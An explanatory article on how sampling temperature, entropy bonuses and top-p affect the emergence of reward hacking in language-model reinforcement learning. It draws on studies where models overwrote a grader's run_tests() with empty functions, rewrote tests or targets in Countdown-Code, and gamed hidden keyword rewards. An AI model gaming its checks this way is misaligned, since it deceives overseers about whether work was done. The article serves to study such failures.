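# Sampling temperature and entropy bonuses as a mutation rate for reward exploits in reinforcement learning

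## Reinforcement learning as selection among sampled behaviors

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, some procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. Companies that build large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, use reinforcement learning late in training. By then the model has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text and to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the model's own finished outputs, such as whether its code passed its tests.

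Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) formalize this stage in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. Each new state is the old text plus one more token, so all the randomness in the process comes from the model's choice of tokens. A rollout is one complete response. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the next token, which here is the model itself.

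A reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. An exploit is a behavior that earns high reward without doing the intended task, and training that spreads exploits is called reward hacking. Developers fix the flaws they find in the reward, but *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites reports from the AI company Anthropic that exploits and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

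Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviors the model has sampled, so an exploit must appear by chance at least once before training can favor it, however high its reward. Similarly, natural selection can't spread a useful mutation through a population of bacteria until the mutation occurs. This similarity suggests that settings that make the model's sampling more random may act like a mutation rate, controlling both how often rare exploits appear and how firmly training can then concentrate on them.

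### A loophole in a coding environment

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built a small environment where one can watch this happen. The model is Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and the tasks are 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt mentions in passing that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but it doesn't show that function or tell the model that it may write one. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the real one and the grader runs it. A function that checks nothing will then pass any code.

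The grader gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A correct solution and a wrong solution with a rigged `run_tests()` both earn 3.5, while an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5.

Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. This is the exploit's base rate, the share of rollouts that contain it before training has reinforced it. The model solved the same problems honestly about 20% of the time. The designers then trained it for 200 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step, which gives 256 rollouts per step and about 51,000 over the run. At the starting base rate, a batch of 256 contains 0.23 attempts on average, or one every four or five steps.

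Hacking took hold after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every run the designers observed. On problems outside the training set, the finished models hacked about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they gave a correct solution but still wrote their own test function. The untrained model and a model trained the same way without the loophole both hacked about 0% of the time. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same environment, hacks made up 24.2% of training rollouts at step 80.

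The designers tested whether the model had only misread the prompt and thought that writing the test function was part of the job. The behavior persisted when they drew the function's name at random from ten alternatives during evaluation, so the model had not merely memorized a string. Hacking also emerged under a prompt explaining that `run_tests()` checks the cases with assertions and raises an error on any failure, but only at about 21%, compared with 79% originally. They ran that version only once, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is noise, but ambiguity in the original prompt may have caused some of the hacking.

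The exploit also came in many forms. Some rollouts wrote a test function containing only `pass` or `return`, some printed results without checking them, and others tested a few hardcoded cases. Dozens of different programs can exploit the grader in the same way.

### One training step

The algorithm behind these runs is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of $K$ responses, and the grader gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

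$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. The update then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y_i$ to prompt $x$. Each gradient in the sum is the direction that makes one response more likely. A positive advantage pushes the model that way and a negative advantage pushes it back. Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference copy of the model. The next batch comes from the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

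PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how good a typical answer would be. GRPO estimates this from the group of responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says this is why practitioners sample so many responses per prompt. Shao's team sampled 64 per question.

If all 16 responses to a hard LeetCode problem compile but fail the tests, each gets a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If one of the 16 instead defines an empty `run_tests()`, the average reward rises to 0.6875 and the standard deviation to 0.75. The hack then gets an advantage of 3.75 and the other responses get −0.25 each, so this single sample pushes the model strongly toward hacking.

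The push weakens as more siblings pass. Li and colleagues give the advantage of a passing response in a group where $k$ of $K$ pass and the rest receive the same failing reward:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

With $K = 16$, this is 1.68 when four responses pass, 0.97 when eight pass and zero when all of them do. The formula gives every passing response the same value because the grader doesn't distinguish between ways of passing. A hack gains little on a problem the model already solves half the time, but a great deal on a problem the model never solves.

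### Temperature, entropy and the entropy bonus

At each position the model computes a score, the logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns logits $z_j$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

The divisor $T$ is the temperature. Rollout temperature is the value of $T$ in force when the model writes its training responses. At $T = 1$ the model samples from its own distribution. Lower values sharpen that distribution and higher values flatten it. Take four candidate tokens with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0:

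| Token (logit) | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3) | 76.3% | 64.4% | 52.3% |
| B (2) | 18.3% | 23.7% | 26.8% |
| C (1) | 4.4% | 8.7% | 13.8% |
| D (0) | 1.0% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 cuts the most likely token's probability by about a third and multiplies the least likely token's by about seven. Rare options are the most sensitive to temperature, so the setting could matter for an exploit that starts at 0.09%.

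Many training runs add a cutoff called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total and discards the rest. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 in their own runs of the LeetCode environment. With those settings, token D in the table would never appear, since A, B and C already cover 99%.

The last row of the table is the entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and for four options it peaks at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when all are equally likely. Policy entropy is the entropy of the model's choices, and it depends on which choices are counted. They can be next tokens (token-level entropy) or whole behaviors (strategy-level entropy), such as whether a response writes its own `run_tests()` or leaves it alone.

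Entropy over strategies can differ greatly from entropy over tokens. Before training, 0.09% of responses touched the function, so the entropy of the choice between touching it and not was about 0.007 nats, even though the model may have been unsure about many individual tokens. That entropy would rise to 0.69 nats if half the responses touched the function, then fall to about 0.25 at the 93% that the finished models reached. As an exploit spreads, it therefore makes the mix of strategies more diverse at first, then less diverse.

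An entropy bonus works on the training objective. In place of maximizing expected reward $J$ alone, the algorithm maximizes

$$J(\theta) + \lambda H(\pi_\theta),$$

where the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of becoming too certain. In practice $H$ is usually the token-level entropy, averaged over positions. Yang and colleagues class temperature sampling and entropy regularization together as tools for exploration, but they act at different points. Temperature changes which responses the current model happens to write and leaves its parameters alone. The bonus adds a gradient of its own, so its effect accumulates in the parameters step after step.

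### Mutation, selection and fitness

In genetics, a mutation is a change that makes a copy differ from its parent, and the mutation rate is the chance of such a change per copy. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that an individual of a given type leaves. Selection is the shift in the make-up of a population that follows when types differ in fitness. If a type makes up a share $x$ of the population, has fitness $w$, and the average fitness is $\bar w$, its share in the next generation is

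$$x' = x\,\frac{w}{\bar w}.$$

A type with fitness 1.1, where the average is 1.0, grows from 1% to 1.1% of the population in one generation, and after a few dozen generations it is no longer rare. Its growth depends on its fitness relative to the average, and GRPO makes a similar comparison when it subtracts the group mean from each sample's reward.

| Training run | Population |
|---|---|
| Rollout | Individual |
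| Strategy (solve the problem, overwrite `run_tests()`) | Type |
| Reward advantage over the group | Selective advantage |
| Departure from the dominant strategy | Mutation |
| Training step | Generation |
| Takeover of the rollouts by an exploit | Spread of a type from rare to dominant |

Comparing runs requires a definition of when takeover begins. Deng and colleagues use the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts contain reward hacking.

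There is some evidence that describing a model only by its strategies loses little of the information needed to predict when hacking begins. The simulator SimHack ignores the model's billions of parameters and tracks only the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else for each prompt. After fitting on a handful of small training runs, it predicted the median onset of hacking in training setups it had not seen with an average error of 11.3%. This supports describing training in terms of strategies more than it supports the analogy with genetics, because SimHack learns its update rule from data instead of borrowing one from genetics.

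The same simulator also shows a limit of the analogy. An individual in a population leaves copies of itself, whereas a rollout changes parameters that every prompt shares, so a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on problems where the model has never tried it. SimHack needs a separate term for this spillover, which Deng's team uses to identify the prompts most likely to spread hacking to others. Some of what looks like new mutation on a prompt is therefore spillover from other prompts.

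Fitness is also less stable in reinforcement learning than in the textbook model of selection. In a group of 16 samples, a hack's advantage falls from 3.75 to zero as more of the other samples pass, so an exploit becomes less favored as it spreads. The mutation rate changes too, because a language model's chance of departing from its main strategy depends on the policy being trained, whereas a bacterium's rate of copying errors is largely independent of which type is winning.

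More randomness may help or hinder an exploit, depending on how common the exploit already is. Before the first hack appears, it should help. Training cannot amplify a hack that was never sampled, and a flatter distribution should make the first one appear sooner. Once hacking is common, the effect could reverse, because any departure from the dominant strategy is then a departure from the exploit. Geneticists call the extreme case the error threshold, a mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep even the fittest type concentrated. Whether the temperatures and entropy bonuses that developers use come near such a point depends partly on how much a change in temperature affects the frequency of a behavior that starts out at one response in a thousand.

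## How rollout temperature changes the chance of sampling an exploit

Suppose that at some point in its answer a model can go one of two ways. One next token starts the exploit and the other starts an honest attempt. If the exploit token has logit $z_h$ and the honest token has logit $z_0$, the softmax formula makes the odds of the exploit $e^{(z_h - z_0)/T}$. Write $o$ for the odds at $T = 1$. At any other temperature the odds are

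$$o_T = o^{1/T}.$$

The same rule holds for the ratio between any two tokens, however many other tokens there are. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives the general form, in which tempering raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) contains a short proof. Anyone who knows the probabilities at $T = 1$ can therefore calculate the effect of temperature without the logits.

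For a rare choice, odds and probability are nearly equal, so a probability $p$ becomes about $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. The table below applies this to an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, in a run with 256 rollouts per step. The example is illustrative, with an invented base rate and a single choice that determines whether a rollout uses the exploit.

| Rollout temperature | Chance per rollout | Average wait in rollouts | Average wait in steps |
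|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0002% | 518,000 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 39 |
| 1.2 | 0.046% | 2,150 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 465 | 2 |

The average wait for the first exploit is $1/p_T$ rollouts, where $p_T$ is the chance that a rollout at temperature $T$ contains an exploit. Individual runs vary widely around this average, and at $T = 1$ one in twenty would wait more than 117 steps. The chance that $N$ rollouts contain at least one exploit is $1 - (1 - p_T)^N$. The LeetCode runs lasted 200 steps, or about 51,000 rollouts. If training did not change $p_T$ before the first exploit, a run of that length would sample at least one with 99.4% probability at $T = 1$ and 9% probability at $T = 0.7$. In about nine of ten runs at $T = 0.7$, the exploit would never be sampled and so could not be reinforced.

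Researchers use temperatures in this range. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes $T = 1$ as the default in most work that trains models on automatically checkable rewards, and compares it with a cooler setting of 0.6 and a hotter one of 1.2. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 makes the 1-in-10,000 exploit about 2,000 times more likely.

Raising the temperature increases the probability of rarer behaviors by a larger factor. At $T = 1.5$, a behavior at 1% rises to 4.5%, a behavior at 1 in 10,000 becomes 21 times as common, and a behavior at one in a million becomes 100 times as common. A higher temperature narrows the gap between the rare and common options at a fork, but never makes the rare option more likely than the common one.

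### When the base rate is not enough

The rule applies to a fork, but experimenters measure a base rate over whole responses and many prompts, so two exploits with the same base rate can respond to temperature quite differently.

Two exploits with similar base rates can respond differently to temperature, partly because the improbability can sit in one token or be spread over several. If an exploit needs two choices of 1% each, temperature affects it almost exactly as it affects a single choice of 1 in 10,000. An exploit that needs thirteen 50/50 choices also has a base rate of about 1 in 8,000, but temperature doesn't change it, because temperature raises odds to a power and odds of 1 stay at 1. Real exploits presumably lie between these extremes. A model that almost never considers tampering with a test has one very unlikely token on its path to the exploit, while a model that often considers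 it but must then make several unforced choices to carry it out has many mildly unlikely ones.

The other reason is variation between prompts. Suppose the exploit never occurs on 99% of prompts and occurs in 1% of responses on the rest. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but the rule now applies to a rate of 1 in 100. At $T = 1.5$ the expected wait is about 9 steps, compared with 2 if every prompt had the same rate, and at $T = 0.7$ it is about 280 steps, compared with 2,000. Variation between prompts therefore reduces the effect of temperature in both directions. Mattei and Loureiro make a related point about classifiers, that heating spreads out the prediction for each input but not necessarily the average over inputs.

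Plugging an overall base rate into $p^{1/T}$ therefore probably exaggerates the effect of temperature. A better estimate would require the exploit's probability on each prompt and at each token, which can't be worked out from a count of hacked responses.

### The exploit also has to be completed

An exploit such as a rigged `run_tests()` may be only a few tokens long, but it earns little if the code around it doesn't run. A higher temperature that makes the model more likely to start the exploit also makes a stray bracket or a misspelled variable more likely at every later token. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of a mistake that ruins the response, a response of $L$ tokens avoids such mistakes with probability $(1 - e)^L$. The chance that a cell copies a whole gene without an error has the same form.

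The chance of sampling a working exploit is then the chance of starting it times the chance of finishing it. The next table uses $L = 300$ and assumes an error rate for each temperature. These error rates are also illustrative, not measured.

| Rollout temperature | Starts the exploit | Assumed error per token | Finishes 300 tokens | Working exploits | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
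| 1 | 0.010% | 0.1% | 74% | 0.0074% | 53 |
| 1.2 | 0.046% | 0.3% | 41% | 0.019% | 21 |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 2% | 0.23% | 0.0005% | 780 |

At $T = 0.7$ the wait would be about 2,000 steps even if the model never made a mistake. The best temperature for finding the exploit is therefore somewhere in the middle. $T = 1.5$ had the shortest wait in the first table, but its wait is now about 15 times as long as the wait at $T = 1$.

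The fork rule gives some guidance on how much this depends on the assumed error rates. If each position has one wrong token with a probability of 0.1% at $T = 1$, the rule raises that probability to 0.3% at $T = 1.2$ and 1% at $T = 1.5$. If the same 0.1% is divided equally among eight wrong tokens, the total rises to about 0.45% at $T = 1.2$ and 2% at $T = 1.5$, because raising the temperature multiplies smaller probabilities by more. The first set of rates gives a wait of 36 steps at $T = 1.5$, and the second gives 32 steps at $T = 1.2$. In both cases, 1.2 is still the best temperature in the table, but the penalty for going to 1.5 ranges from mild to very large.

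The position of the optimum has a simple form when errors follow the fork rule. With $p$ and $e$ as the probabilities at $T = 1$, the logarithm of the chance of a working exploit is approximately

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln p - L\,e^{1/T},$$

where $e^{1/T}$ is the error rate raised to the power $1/T$. This expression peaks when

$$L\,e^{1/T} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln e}.$$

The left side is the average number of ruinous mistakes per response. For $p = 0.0001$ and $e = 0.001$ the right side is 1.33, so the exploit is most likely to be sampled at the temperature where responses average 1.33 such mistakes. That temperature is about 2.2 for 30-token responses, 1.3 for 300 tokens, and 0.9 for 3,000 tokens. Short exploits are therefore most likely to be sampled at high temperatures, while for long responses even the default temperature can be too high.

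A more general result supports the shape of the curve, though not the particular numbers. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the likelihood of any fixed response rises to a single peak and then falls as the temperature increases. With $\beta = 1/T$, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens of $\beta z - \ln Z(\beta)$, where $z$ is the chosen token's logit and $Z$ is the softmax denominator. Mattei and Loureiro show that the second derivative of $\ln Z$ is the variance of the logits, which can't be negative, so the log-probability is a concave function of $\beta$ and has only one peak. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to an exploit, because an exploit is a family of many responses and a sum of single-peaked curves can have several peaks. Still, a rare exploit has to become scarcer at both extremes, because very high temperatures turn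 every response into random tokens and very low temperatures leave only the response made of the most likely tokens.

Dang's team uses the result to choose the temperature during training. Their algorithm calculates how likely each sampled response would have been under several candidate temperatures, then shifts probability toward the temperatures that make high-advantage responses more likely. They tested it on mathematical problems, where a high reward usually means a correct answer. With a flawed reward, the response with the highest advantage may be a hack, and the algorithm would then move the temperature toward the value most likely to produce hacks.

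### Heating some tokens and not others

A single temperature forces one trade-off on the whole response, but the temperature can instead vary within a response. In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) start each response at a high temperature and lower it as the model writes. Their default temperature starts at 1.2 and falls toward a floor of 0.1 for small models or 0.8 for a model with seven billion parameters. They argue that early tokens set the direction of an answer and later ones fill in details. In support, they found that average token-level entropy falls with position in the answers of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

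This schedule raises the odds at an early fork and keeps the completion factor close to 1. If the exploit in the example starts in the hot region at $T = 1.2$ and the model then writes without mistakes, the wait is 8 steps instead of 21. The schedule lowers the odds of an exploit that branches off late. If a model writes its solution first and decides at the end whether to define `run_tests()`, that decision falls in the cold region. At the floor of 0.1, the odds of a 1-in-10,000 choice are raised to the tenth power, which gives about $10^{-40}$. The position of the fork can therefore matter more than the average temperature.

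Another design raises the temperature only where the model is uncertain. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, compute the entropy of each next-token distribution and apply a higher temperature where the entropy is above a moving threshold. This is meant to vary the reasoning while protecting facts. If the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing an exploit over the honest solution at some token, the entropy there is only about 0.001 nats, so this method would apply the lower temperature. It would vary the wording of the honest solution without making the exploit any more likely, unless the model became uncertain about whether to use the exploit.

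### Temperature on tokens is not temperature on responses

Samplers apply temperature to each token separately, so raising it doesn't necessarily make every unlikely response more likely. Tempering whole responses would mean raising the probability of each complete text to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum over all possible texts. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, since the number of texts grows exponentially with length. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls per-token tempering a myopic approximation, because it rescales the next token's probabilities without regard to what that token leads to.

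The difference matters for exploits because some strategies can be written in more ways than others. Suppose a model can write an honest solution in 9,999 ways and the exploit in only one, that all 10,000 texts are equally likely, and that the first token decides which strategy the model follows. Tempering whole responses would leave this uniform distribution unchanged, so the exploit would stay at 0.01% at any temperature. Tempering tokens changes the odds at the first token, which are 9,999 to 1 against the exploit, and gives the same figures as before: 0.0002% at $T = 0.7$ and 0.22% at $T = 1.5$. The effect of token-level temperature depends only on how the model divides its probability at the tokens where the strategies diverge, regardless of how many ways each strategy can be written.

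Mattei and Loureiro found that raising the temperature at each token can make whole responses less diverse. Their example is a text of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is nearly a coin flip, and after a 0 it is almost always 0. At very low temperatures the model mostly starts with 1, so the second token is hard to predict. Heating makes it start with 0 more often, and the second token is then predictable. With their parameters, the entropy of the two-token text falls from about 1.08 nats at $T = 0.1$ to 1.05 at $T = 0.5$. The drop is small, and they leave open whether the effect matters in real language models. But this toy example shows that a higher temperature is guaranteed to increase variety only for the individual token, not for the whole response.

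In their survey of exploration methods, Yang and colleagues observe that a model can produce many variations of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy. A mutation rate defined as the chance of departing from the dominant strategy can therefore stay low while token-level entropy rises, if the extra randomness mostly affects names, comments and phrasing.

### What top-p does to rare tokens

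Top-p sampling sets the probability of every token it discards to zero, and Dang and colleagues give 0.95 as the typical cutoff. At a two-way fork where the exploit has a 1-in-10,000 chance, the honest token's 99.99% already exceeds the cutoff, so the sampler never draws the exploit. The expected wait is infinite, rather than 39 or 2,000 steps, as long as the model's probabilities don't change.

If the sampler applies temperature before the top-p cutoff, raising the temperature can make it possible to sample an exploit token that the cutoff would otherwise remove. At a two-way fork with a threshold of 0.95, the token survives only if its probability after temperature scaling is above 5%. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at $T = 1$ needs a temperature above 3.1 to reach that, and no response of any length would remain coherent at that setting. Lowering the temperature makes the cutoff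 stricter. At $T = 0.7$ and the same threshold, a token needs a probability of more than 11% at $T = 1$ to survive.

Deng and colleagues used these settings in the LeetCode environment, and the model still learned to hack. An exploit that required a single one-in-a-thousand token could not have appeared in those runs. The model probably reached the exploit it learned through several moderately unlikely choices, or one branch toward it was already fairly common on some prompts. Top-p therefore affects which exploits can appear during training, as well as how often they appear. It removes those that depend on one very unlikely token and leaves those that the model can reach through a series of plausible steps.

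Zhuang and colleagues cite an argument that reinforcement learning is limited to what the starting model can produce, because it can't explore outputs with zero probability. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so without truncation an output can be very unlikely but not impossible. Truncation makes the limit strict, because the sampler never picks tokens that fall below its threshold. The limit can still move during training, since an update on one prompt can also raise the exploit token's probability on another prompt until it passes the threshold. An exploit learned on prompts where it is easy to sample can therefore spread to prompts where the sampler used to exclude it.

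### What the model learns from a high-temperature sample

So far, this section has covered only how temperature affects which responses are sampled. Whether the extra exploits change the model depends on how the training code computes the loss. The sampler draws responses using tempered probabilities, but the update adjusts the logits, so the loss can be computed with either tempered or untempered probabilities.

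Consider the two-way fork again, and let $g$ be the reward gap between the exploit and the honest attempt. Subtract the average reward as GRPO does, and leave out the division by the standard deviation for simplicity. The average push that one rollout gives to the gap between the two logits is then

- $p_T(1 - p_T)\,g / T$ if the loss uses the tempered probabilities;
- $p_T(1 - p_T)\,g$ if the loss uses the probabilities at $T = 1$ and ignores the mismatch;
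- $p(1 - p)\,g$ if the loss uses the probabilities at $T = 1$ and corrects for the mismatch.

The correction in the last case is an importance weight. It multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio between its probability under the policy in training and its probability under the sampler. Training code usually caps the weights, because a rare token with a huge weight can destabilize a run. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, caps them at 2. For the exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the push compares with ordinary training at $T = 1$ as follows:

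| How the code computes the loss | Sampling at T = 0.8 | Sampling at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With the tempered probabilities | 0.125 times | 14 times |
| At T = 1, no correction | 0.1 times | 21 times |
| At T = 1, full importance weights | 1 times | 1 times |
| At T = 1, weights capped at 2 | 0.2 times | 1 times |

A genetic mutation is passed on when the organism reproduces. Sampling at a high temperature leaves the logits unchanged, so by itself it is closer to a chance variation in one organism's development than to a mutation. It has a lasting effect only through the update, and that effect depends on the loss. With the tempered or uncorrected loss, each extra exploit raises the exploit's logit, so later batches contain more exploits at any temperature, and heating works much like a higher mutation rate. With full correction, the update discounts the extra exploits by the same factor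 by which heating multiplied them. The model receives a small push every couple of steps instead of a large one every 39 steps, but the average push is the same. Heating then makes the timing of discovery more regular without adding heritable variation.

Cooling behaves differently because of the cap. A sampler at 0.8 draws the exploit a tenth as often, so the full correction would count each draw ten times. The cap limits that factor to two, and most of the exploit's contribution to the gradient is lost. Pan notes that the weight corrects the gradient on the responses the sampler drew but doesn't affect which ones it draws. If cooling or top-p keeps the sampler from ever producing the exploit, the weight can't restore the missing contribution.

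A default setting can determine which case applies in practice. Pan reports that verl, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, applies one temperature to both sampling and the loss. He had to patch it to keep the loss at $T = 1$ while cooling the sampler. He also found that vLLM, the software that generated his responses, by default records each token's probability before tempering. Importance weights built from those records compare the wrong distributions, so a run that appears to correct for temperature doesn't. In the fork example, the recorded probability of the exploit would be 0.01% even though the sampler drew it 0.22% of the time, so the 21-fold excess would enter the update uncorrected.

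*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that rollouts sampled at $T \neq 1$ come from a different policy than the one whose probabilities appear in a $T = 1$ objective. *Let It Calm* shows that importance weights inflate the variance of the gradient by a factor that is smallest at $T = 1$ and grows as $T$ moves away in either direction. The factor multiplies over tokens, so 1.01 per token becomes about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. This is one reason to cap the weights and to apply them token by token.

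Some experimental evidence supports matching the loss to the sampler. Zhuang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the tempered probabilities in the update, and again with a fixed base temperature instead. The matched version performed better and trained more stably, especially early on. Pan ran a cooled sampler without correction, and all three runs on the math benchmark GSM8K collapsed. A run on the harder MATH benchmark fell from 70% to 56% accuracy and then recovered. His sampler also lagged up to 95 updates behind the model, so temperature was not the only source of mismatch. Neither experiment involved an exploit or measured how much of a temperature change gets passed on to the model.

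Under the matched loss, the model can also learn to cancel the effect of temperature. The tempered distribution depends only on the logits divided by $T$, so a model that multiplies all its logits by $T$ recovers the distribution it had before heating. Training pushes the model in this direction because hot sampling causes mistakes that lower reward. The rate of departures can therefore change during a run even if the rollout temperature is fixed. The trained model also favors its preferred choices more strongly at $T = 1$ than its hot training rollouts suggest. If the model picks an exploit at a fork 90% of the time while training at $T = 1.5$, the odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1 when a user samples the same model at $T = 1$, and the model picks the exploit 96% of the time.

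## How base rate and number of rollouts set the onset of hacking in experiments

In a population of $N$ individuals with mutation rate $\mu$, about $N\mu$ new mutants appear in each generation, so a large population that mutates slowly can produce a rare mutation as fast as a small population that mutates quickly. The matching quantity in reinforcement learning is the supply of exploits, which is the number of rollouts per step times the probability that a rollout contains the exploit. Rollout temperature affects only the probability. The main experiments on supply changed the number of rollouts or raised the base rate by means other than rollout temperature, so they show how much supply matters but not whether temperature is a good way to change it.

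The effect of supply depends on which stage of a run takes longest. If it is collecting the first rewarded exploits, doubling the base rate should halve the time to takeover. If exploits appear immediately and growth takes most of the time, doubling the base rate should save only a fixed number of steps. In the textbook model, selection multiplies the odds of a favored type by the same factor every generation, so a type that starts out twice as common stays one doubling ahead.

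### Planted keywords

The widest range of base rates appears in Prime Intellect's blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which describes small, cheap training runs. The company had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden extra reward for using a chosen word. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

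| Rewarded word | Base rate | Steps until half of responses contain it | Steps at a constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 28 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |

The values in the last column are calculated by assuming that the odds of using the word grow by about 25% per step, which fits both "midnight" and "forgotten". The three rarer words took roughly twice as long as this predicts, or longer.

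Prime Intellect concludes that each doubling of the base rate above 1% brings the onset of hacking three to five steps earlier, and that the base rate has less effect below 1% because an early search phase takes up most of the time. Only "copper" and "ocean", with onsets one step apart, fit the second claim. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and needed at least 55 more steps, so rarity seems to delay onset more below 1% than above it.

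Waiting for "Tuesday" to first appear can't explain much of that delay, because at 0.16% and 128 responses per step it should appear about once every five steps. More likely, a rare behavior keeps growing slowly after it has appeared, because the size of the update depends on how many rewarded examples the batch contains. In the textbook model of selection, rarity doesn't slow growth this way.

"Tuesday" may also have been harder to fit into the stories. Rewarding it raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, and made "crystal" and "lantern" less common. Rewarding "copper" barely changed the rest of the text.

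The measured base rates are uncertain too. They all match whole counts out of 640 samples, with one for "Tuesday", two for "copper" and three for "ocean". If that was the sample size, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The post also gives only one onset for each word, with no repeated runs. The company used the same post to launch a program of free credits on its training platform.

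Prime Intellect concludes that no base rate is too low for hacking to emerge, but the rarest word it tested was more common than the LeetCode exploit, which started at 0.09%. A word with a base rate of one in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in 12,800 responses. In principle, rarity may only delay an exploit, but a training run has a limited number of steps and may end before the exploit emerges.

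The company also held supply fixed and varied the task. In these runs the hidden word was always "silver", and the visible reward came from following writing rules such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences.

| How the visible reward worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
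| Any one passed check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

When every response gets the same visible score, only the hidden word separates a good sample from a bad one. Visible scores also separate samples if they vary and can still improve. The onset of hacking varied by a factor of two with the same prompt and hidden reward. Banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made hacking stronger, apparently because the ban capped the visible score.

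Instructions in the prompt may have changed the base rate. In one set of runs, the model began hacking at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals, and at step 64 without that instruction. A model with three billion parameters also began earlier with the instruction, at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even when the instruction forbids them. Counting how often each prompt produces "silver" before training would test this.

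### Contaminated training data

Companies often fine-tune a model on example answers before reinforcement learning, and those examples can raise an exploit's base rate. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file holds the test. It can edit both, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything or change the target to a number it can reach. The reward depends on the test, and a separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, shows which passes were hacks.

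Of eight open models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. Each run sampled more than 100,000 responses, so a hack with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 should have appeared at least ten times. Either these six models produce the hack even less often, or a few scattered hacks weren't enough for hacking to take over.

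Khalifa's team then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. All of them had passed the test, a common filter for such data, but about 190 (1.2%) were hacks that o4-mini came up with on its own. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, however, several began to hack within 100 steps, and the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. When the team removed the hacks from the data and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

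The contaminated data therefore changed the outcome even though hacking was not easy to see when reinforcement learning began. But the hacking rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B, and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

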